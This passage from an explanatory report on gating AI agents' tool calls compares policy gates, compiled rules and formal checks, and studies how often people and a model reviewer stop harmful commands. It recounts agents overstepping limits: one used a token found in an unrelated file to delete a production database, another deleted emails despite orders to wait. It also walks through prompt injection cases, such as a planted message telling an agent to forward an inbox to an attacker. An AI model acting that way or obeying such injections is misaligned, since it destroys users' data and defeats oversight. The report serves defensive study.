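Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the rejection as correct if the solution did not include that call. The table pools the rejections from several runs.

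| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the policy doesn't allow the customer to cancel | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't looked up in the same session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a booking | 9 | 9 (100%) |

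Of the baggage gate's 42 audited rejections, 40 were wrong. The gate always returns the same result for the same call, so it would repeat these mistakes. The audit covers only rejected calls, so it doesn't show how many forbidden calls the gates let through.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but their evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. In a separate test, they started with these four gates and one more, then removed one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points. Removing any other gate, even the passenger gate, which had made no wrong rejections, raised success by 3 to 6 points. They give no confidence intervals for these changes. Success moved by 5 points even on tasks where no gate fired, so the changes may be mostly noise.

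A gate's rejection helps only if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish the task. On one task, the same gate kept rejecting the agent's attempts, and the agent failed all five runs. On another, the simulated customer gave a false date to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The cancellation gate used the booking record, so it blocked the cancellation even though the model believed the customer.

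### Stronger models and stricter tools

A far more capable model may still need gates to follow the policy. When Reddy and colleagues tried the same four gates with GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They call this result suggestive. The confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and they didn't repeat the experiment. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, and most of those rejections were probably correct, because success on the affected tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, although three of those tasks got worse.

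*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that compiles written policies into gates, reports the same kind of silent violation in a 26-billion-parameter model. The model's state-changing calls broke the policy 36.8% of the time, even under the more lenient of two readings.

Gates did not improve success on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools themselves refuse most forbidden calls. Agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug in a gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. They recommend leaving out gates that duplicate a tool's own checks. Another option is to build the rules into the tool, which also protects it from callers that bypass the gate.

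The other control was the Berkeley benchmark, where the gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks. The success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. This gate checked only the schema, so we can infer little from the result about gates that consult a database.

The positive results all come from one set of airline tasks, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates with those tasks in view before testing them on the same tasks. The gain was 30 points when they counted only eight tasks chosen for frequent violations, so its size depends heavily on the choice of tasks. They also didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked equally well. That couldn't have helped with the false date, because the model had the facts wrong, but it might have helped elsewhere.

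Gates also can't apply every rule. Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to rules that a program can check from the call and the current state. A gate can enforce "Never refund more than the customer paid", but it can't enforce "Be generous to customers who have had a terrible experience" unless the shop first defines a terrible experience in terms of its records.

### Different rules for every task

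The shop's gate can use the same rules in every conversation, because the agent always does the same job. A personal assistant is harder to restrict. It needs permission to send email when its user asks it to write to a colleague, but that permission is dangerous when the user only wants a summary of the inbox.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a policy that changes during the task. The policy is a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. A condition can be an exact value, a text pattern or a wildcard that accepts anything. Rules can allow or forbid calls, and the program blocks any call that matches no rule.

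In their main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. The policy develops as follows:

1. At the start, the agent may only search for emails from Alice with the right subject line.
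2. After the agent opens Alice's email, a language model proposes adding permission to read 20 recent emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes that Slack messages may go only to `alice`, and the program applies this change automatically because it narrows the policy.
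4. The agent reads the injected message. Even if the injection fools the model into proposing a rule that allows emails to Eve, that rule would widen the policy, and the approver can refuse it.
5. The agent tries to forward the inbox. No rule allows it to send email, so the program blocks the call and returns an error. The agent goes on to post the summary.

An SMT solver, a program that answers logical questions about sets of conditions, determines whether a change widens the policy. The language model can therefore propose a bad rule, but it can't widen the policy by itself. The operator can refuse every proposal to widen the policy, have a person review each one, or accept them all, which would give up most of the protection.

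Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo required approval.

These rules restrict the destination of what the agent sends more tightly than the content. The Slack rule in the example accepts any text as long as the recipient is `alice`, so an injection could still make the agent include a false claim or a malicious link in the summary without breaking any rule. Progent's example policy also contains no running totals, so the shop would still need its own gate to check how much of the lamp's price it had already refunded.

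### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran inside the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it hit a credential problem, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups appeared to be gone too, and the most recent other copy Crane could restore was three months old.

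Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API deleted the data immediately, whereas a person who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

Railway checked the request and correctly applied its rule, which let anyone with a valid token carry out any operation the token covered. But the rule was too broad. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nothing warned him it could also delete data.

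The two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have created a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented this deletion. But the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and Crane also needed a limit on what it could do there. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

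A gate on the agent's ordinary database tools would not have helped, because the agent sent its request from the command line. A gate that searched PocketOS's commands for `volumeDelete` could still have missed the request, because an agent that can write and run programs can make the same request in many other forms. It is safer to keep powerful tokens where the agent can't read them. In the shop, only the program that runs the refund gate should hold the key to the payment company's system. If the agent can find that key in a file, it can pay refunds without calling `issue_refund`.

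Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and leaves no tokens on the user's disk. The fixed set restricts only the calls an agent makes through that connection. An agent that finds an old token elsewhere can still bypass it, so his claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Why the agent deleted the data is less certain. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's explanation of an earlier action is new text, which can be plausible without giving the real cause. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent saw deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else, but he offers no separate evidence for this. The evidence for the token, the request and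 the deletion doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

The outcome was better than Crane first feared. He wrote on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site for disasters. ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* attributes the recovery to those copies. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

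Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1. The company had introduced the delay in August 2025 (*Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025), so for about eight months people could undo their own deletions but not an agent's. Abdelwahab also promised to review how customers choose a token's access, but the May changelog lists no change to tokens.

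### The OpenClaw deletion

Two months before the PocketOS case, an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her instructions, which asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to.

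Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she posted screenshots of her messages ordering it to stop. These accounts all rely on her posts, but she was the user and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

The cause is less certain. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thinks her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more, and that this removed her instruction. She had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) also attributes the failure to the size of the inbox.

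If Yue is right, a gate would have prevented the deletion. OpenClaw's program could have refused every call to delete an email until she approved it, and stored her approval outside the conversation. Compaction would then have had no effect on the rule. The agent later told her it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval before acting, but that rule is also text that the model can ignore.

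## How does a written policy become gate rules, and what do faulty rules cost?

A written policy becomes gate rules when someone restates it as conditions that a program can check. A language model can do much of this work, but some of its rules will be faulty. In one test, 37% of the rules a model proposed for an airline and 13% of those for a shop were defective. A faulty rule can block the agent's own lookups, refuse legitimate work, or never block anything.

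### One sentence of refund policy

Suppose the shop's policy reads "Refund only unopened goods, within 30 days, unless the customer was misled." The three clauses differ in how much a program can decide.

| Clause | What a gate can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | Today's date against the order records | Whether the 30 days start at the order or at delivery |
| Unopened | Whether the warehouse has logged the returned item as unopened | Everything, until the item comes back |
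| Customer was misled | Whether an employee has recorded that finding | Whether the product page really was misleading |

For the last clause, a person still makes the judgement, and the gate only checks for a record of it. This works only if the agent can't write that record itself.

The word "unless" is also ambiguous. It could waive both conditions or just the deadline:

```text
A: (unopened and within 30 days) or misled
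B: unopened and (within 30 days or misled)
```

A customer who opened a misdescribed kettle after a week gets a refund under reading A but not under reading B. Employees can settle such cases as they come up, but a gate's rules must settle them in advance. A model that translates the policy into rules may simply pick one reading.

Even a perfect translation would cause trouble here, because the policy has no rule for damaged goods. The customer with the broken lamp had to open the box to discover the damage, so version B refuses her refund, and version A allows it only if the shop counts a broken lamp as misleading.

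### Three sources of rules

Engineers can write the rules by hand, as Reddy and colleagues did for their four airline gates. They can ask a manager what a sentence in the policy means, but they have to revisit the code whenever the policy changes. A language model can instead compile the policy into rules once, and people can inspect those rules before the gate uses them. A model can also write new rules for every task, as in Progent. Rules written this way can fit the user's request closely, but a person would have to review each new set.

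*NOMOS* compares the first two sources on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The agent completed 42.8% of runs with 16 hand-written rules, 47.6% with 10 rules compiled by a small model, and 46.4% with 14 rules compiled by a frontier model. Only the 4.8-point gap between the hand-written rules and the small model's rules is statistically significant, and barely so (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 9.6). The results suggest that compiled rules can be good enough to use, but they don't show that models write better rules than engineers, because the compiler's makers also wrote the hand-written rules. Compiling the rules with the frontier model cost $1.02, and the small model ran on the makers' own hardware.

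### How NOMOS compiles a policy

The compiler works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. Parse: a program splits the policy into clauses.
2. Extract: the model proposes rules for each clause. It picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Resolve: a program checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. It keeps only rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
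4. Materialize: a program writes out the final rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The fixed list matters because an earlier version let the model phrase conditions freely, and some of the resulting rules blocked exactly what the policy permitted. People still have to write the list and the code that evaluates each condition. If the list has no condition for "the customer was misled", the model can't express that clause of the policy.

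The retail policy tells the agent to identify the customer at the start of every conversation, by email address or by name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. That included the two lookup tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler exempted the two lookups, using its table of which tools can satisfy each condition.

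This check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other's lookups. When the makers wrote such a pair as a test, the gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

The third pass found these defects:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 |
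| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

These totals combine five runs, so the same mistake can count several times. After the repairs, rejections and vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work.

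Rules from a stronger model still need checking. The frontier model proposed an airline rule requiring the agent to identify the customer first, but the airline has no tool for that, so the rule would have blocked all 14 tools.

### Replaying old conversations

A gate rule can run without errors and still contradict the policy it came from. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them.

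To find such rules, the makers replay recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate and completed its task. They count how many calls each rule would have refused, and the program flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

The replay catches only rules that are wrong nearly all the time. The airline's policy forbids changes to the flights in a basic economy booking but allows a change of cabin. One tool makes both changes, and the compiled rule blocked it for every basic economy booking. An audit of 43 refusals included 15 by this rule. All 15 calls tried to change only the cabin, and at least four of the refusals were wrong. The replay had not flagged the rule. The makers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it either.

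A shop could test a new gate the same way before switching it on, by replaying last month's correct refunds through it and having someone read every refusal. This would also catch rules that are only occasionally wrong.

### Did the agent follow the policy?

The developers tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench with an agent that used gemma-4-26B, a small open model. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because the gate's own rules would have missed whatever the compiler had missed.

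| Measure | Airline, without → with gate | Retail, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| State-changing calls that ran | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |
| Runs completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Runs completed without a violation | 32.4% → 47.6% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

The drop in violations is large, but its size depends on the reading of the policy. The figures assume that the customer must confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, violations fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop. Under that reading, the shop's gain in runs completed without a violation almost disappears.

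On the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate but completed slightly more runs, though that increase could be due to chance. On the retail tasks, it made almost as many changes as it did without the gate, so the gate didn't reduce violations there just by stopping the agent from acting.

Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 involved two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover. One of these clauses governs where a refund may go.

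*NOMOS* is a preprint by the system's makers at Corners. They have published the rules, the checking rules and summary logs, but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. Their measurements also involve some judgement. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assess 159 calls, its assessments matched their hand-written rules on only about half. The makers attribute 43 of the 77 disagreements to different readings of the confirmation clause, and 30 to Claude errors that can be seen in the booking and order records.

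### The bill that the gate would not pay

The makers also tested the gate against prompt injection on AgentDojo. This benchmark has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four sets of tasks. The banking policy became three rules. The agent may pay only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history, may set only a password the user supplied, and may make only changes the user asked for.

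With these rules, the share of attacks that succeeded on the banking tasks fell from 46.5% to 0.0%. Without any attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. There were only 16 banking tasks, so this drop could be due to chance. The makers had also revised the policy once based on ordinary runs of these same tasks, so the drop may be larger on other tasks.

A gate that blocks an attack can also block the task the user wants done. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. In the attacked version, the file contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. The gate blocks that payment because the user never named the attacker's account and has never paid it. But the genuine payee's account number also appears only in the file, so the gate blocks the bill payment even when there is no attack.

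A looser rule could accept account numbers from any file the user mentions, but it would then also allow payments to the attacker, because the injection is in that file. The program could instead show the user the account number and ask whether it is right.

Some injected payments went through despite the 0.0% figure. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the injection by paying someone already in the transaction history, which the rules allow. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 of simulated money. Of that, $40,000 went out in four payments during a task that only required answering a question.

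The cost in ordinary work varied far more than the protection:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The rules hurt Slack tasks most because these tasks often require the agent to act on something it has read, such as a link a colleague posted. The rules allow only targets the user named, so they block the colleague's link along with the attacker's.

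An earlier set of Slack rules seemed to block much less ordinary work, with 57.1% of ordinary tasks completed. But one rule checked an argument called `recipient`, which several of the tools it guarded didn't have. The rule never refused calls to those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. When the compiler matched the rule to the right arguments, no attacks succeeded, but completion of ordinary tasks fell to 14.3%.

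### Rules written anew for each task

The NOMOS paper tests Progent on the same banking tasks, with gemma-4-26B as both the agent and the policy writer. The attacker succeeded in 5.6% of runs, and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Of the 16 successful attacks, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy based only on that request can't specify the right account. NOMOS's rule about known recipients doesn't depend on how the user phrases the request.

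The comparison has several limits:

- It covers only Progent's automatic version, because the public code includes no hand-written policies. Shi and colleagues report that attacks fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.
- Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the policies, and the quality of the rules probably depends on the model.
- The difference of 8.3 points in ordinary tasks between the two systems could be due to chance.
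- The makers of one system ran both, on a policy they had written themselves.

Another group's results show how much the ranking depends on the setup. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared Progent with their own system, also called ActGov. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, the agent completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks under Progent, 75.5% under ActGov and 87.8% with no defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent has to find out more as it goes along, it completed 21.7% under Progent, 60.0% under ActGov and 76.7% with no defence. However, ActGov had built its rules from other attack cases in the same benchmarks.

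### What a proof adds

NOMOS's checks find rules that can't work, but they don't prove that a rule does what someone intended. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further. A language model writes the gate as a Python function *p*, together with a formal contract:

{precondition} *p* {postcondition}

Under the contract, if the precondition holds before the function runs, the postcondition must hold afterwards. For the shop, the postcondition could be that whenever the function returns "allow", the order is at most 30 days old or an employee has recorded that the customer was misled. The system first tests the function on examples, then a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work.

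The proof covers cases that no tester thought of, but it shows only that the function matches the contract, which a model also wrote. If the shop counts 30 days from the order but the model counts from delivery in both the function and the contract, the proof succeeds and the gate is wrong. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that a person must check the contract. The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs, which a language model extracts from the agent's data when the gate runs. As with AWS's 90-day rule, a correct rule can give the wrong result if the date it receives is wrong.

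VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to 0% on the ASB benchmark, but the rate was already zero before the system added the formal proof, so this result doesn't show what the proof contributed. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether a web agent follows rules about what particular users may do, VeriGuard caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions. Between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

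*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which uses a different formal method. FORGE states the policy in Datalog, a logic language for databases, and records which messages and tool results could have influenced each call. A rule can then forbid an email to an outsider if the agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret file, even if it read them several steps earlier. Datalog always gives a definite answer, and people can search the rules for contradictions before using them.

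FORGE guarantees that a call won't run if the Datalog rules forbid it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and has correct facts about it. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation of the English policy into rules, so Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the text.

With three frontier models, FORGE raised average success on τ²-bench from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. But a formally precise rule can still be too broad. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with a prompt that repeats the user's request. Adding FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%.

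For a refund gate of a dozen lines, careful reading and good tests probably achieve most of what a proof would. Proofs and solvers seem more useful when a policy has many interacting rules, because people are bad at spotting contradictions between them.

### Where a value came from

Whether a tool call is safe often depends on the source of its arguments. A call with an email address that the user typed is usually fine, but the same call may be an attack if the address came from a stranger's web page. In ActGov, a language model labels each argument's source from a fixed set of labels, and ordinary code applies the rules to those labels to decide whether the call may run. But if an attacker gets the model to label the stranger's address as the user's, the code will apply the wrong rule.

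Before anyone uses the rules, a solver called Z3 searches for a combination of labels that the rules allow but that breaks a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, a model revises the rules. If there is none, the rules meet that requirement for every combination of labels. In tests with four models, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. The main drawback was again in ordinary work, where success fell by 4 to 14 points on AgentDojo and up to 17 points on AgentDyn.

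### Keeping the rules up to date

Before ActGov's gate runs, a model revises its rules when they block normal tasks or miss attacks. The rules then stay fixed while the gate is running. In the main experiment, people reviewed the changes over ten rounds. The resulting rules were specific to the tasks they came from. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules made for AgentDyn. An organization that adds tools without updating its rules could see a similar failure on a smaller scale.

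Recompiling brings a different risk, because a model may translate the same text differently the second time. Two compilations of NOMOS's travel policy produced different checks. One version checked whether the user had named the event that the agent was adding to the calendar. The other checked only whether the user had asked for some change, and under that version an injection added a hotel booking to the calendar of a user who had asked the agent to send an email.

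A shop that changes one sentence of its policy should therefore compare all the old and new rules, not just those for the edited sentence. It can run recent conversations through both sets and have someone review every call where the results differ.

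## How often do people stop a harmful action at an approval prompt?

People approve many harmful actions at approval prompts. In the largest available test, only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command. In two small studies outside programming, people refused 45% and 60% of the actions they should have refused, but such actions were far more common in those studies than in ordinary use. Nobody seems to have published a refusal rate for employees who review an agent's payments or refunds.

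### One dangerous command in each session

The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced a change to the company's programming agent in August. In auto mode, a model reviewer (a second language model that decides whether a pending call may run) replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user answering the prompts.

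The participants were 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The model reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

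| | Model reviewer blocked | Model reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the model reviewer missed. They refused 5.2% of those commands, compared with 14.6% of the ones it blocked, perhaps because the missed commands looked less alarming. Together, the testers and the model reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the model reviewer stopped alone.

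Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The model reviewer's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Part of the drop may be due to differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Planting the dangerous command at a random point would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't describe how the vendor chose the point.

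Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It published the study to support making auto mode the default a week later, and it says auto mode makes its models for long-running work more practical. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It hasn't published the commands alongside the results, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the model reviewer is the better option, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

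Sampling error is a minor concern, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%. It matters more whether the testers behaved like real users. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. This probably made them less careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be plainly dangerous, which should have made refusals more likely. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

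The testers' skills are also unclear, which matters because someone who can't read shell commands has little chance of spotting a dangerous one. Anthropic calls the testers "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison reproduces.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result is consistent with about one person in seven being reliably careful, but also with everyone catching about one dangerous command in seven. A company could identify careful approvers by testing them only in the first case.

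Anthropic also does not report what share of harmless prompts these testers refused. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code users do with prompts in general, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one. That would mean they were paying some attention, though not nearly enough. The model reviewer's 89% is also incomplete without a rate of false blocks, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic found few false blocks in a separate test in March.

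The study compares the model reviewer only with typical approvers, so it doesn't show how the reviewer compares with careful ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

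Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its March figure was 93%, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either number, so the difference may not be a trend. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The rate alone can't establish that. Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. Then:

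approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h* × *m*

If 2% of prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer (*m* = 0, *f* = 0) approves 98% of all prompts. With the same share of harmful prompts, very different reviewers can all approve 97%. The table shows three of them, each with 10,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Harmful calls refused (of 200) | Harmless calls refused (of 9,800) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
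| Catches every harmful call | 200 | 100 | 97% |
| Catches 13.6% of harmful calls | 27 | 273 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 6 | 294 | 97% |

The approval rate limits how many harmful calls people can stop. If they refuse 3 of every 100 prompts, they stop at most 3 harmful calls. If 5 of those 100 prompts were harmful, they would miss at least 2 of the 5, or 40%.

Working out which row of the table describes real users requires knowing which of their approval prompts were for harmful actions, and people disagree about that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper on reviewer fatigue, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two researchers could therefore calculate quite different miss rates from the same log of prompts.

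A planted test avoids this problem because the researcher already knows that the call is harmful. The share of people who approve it is a direct estimate of the miss rate, however common harmful calls are in ordinary work. But the estimate applies only to the kind of call the researcher planted, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than the mistaken refund for the kettle.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they do read plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a harmful one, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach.

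### When nobody looks

Approval rates cover only the prompts that people see, and many users have set up rules that reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had one allowing any Python or Node program, which is nearly as broad because such a program can delete files or send data just as easily. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either 48% or about 24% of active users had given the agent almost unrestricted use of the shell.

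Sixty-two percent of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

Public reports of damage show the same habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, including Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Most come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

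They found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of these, an automatic setting had approved the action, so nobody reviewed it. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. At least six reports had both problems.

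One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The model contributed to 168 reports and the surrounding software to 218, both more than user review did. One report can have several causes. Other safeguards had often already failed before a person approved the action.

These numbers can't give a miss rate. Someone who refuses a harmful command has no damage to report, so the collection contains almost no cases where a person stopped the action. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe actual harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. These labels are somewhat uncertain because the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

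After a harmful action went through, the user noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that made clear whether they had noticed. That share is probably too high for accidents in general, because people can't report damage they haven't seen. Users often noticed too late, and in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, they could not recover some or all of the data.

### Why the flagged sessions don't settle it

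Anthropic also compared real sessions with and without the model reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows in a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

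Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the planted test, this evidence comes from real work, but auto mode was optional at the time, so users chose their own mode. Anthropic advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes work themselves. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would include more work on production systems than the auto mode sessions, and serious harm is easier to cause there.

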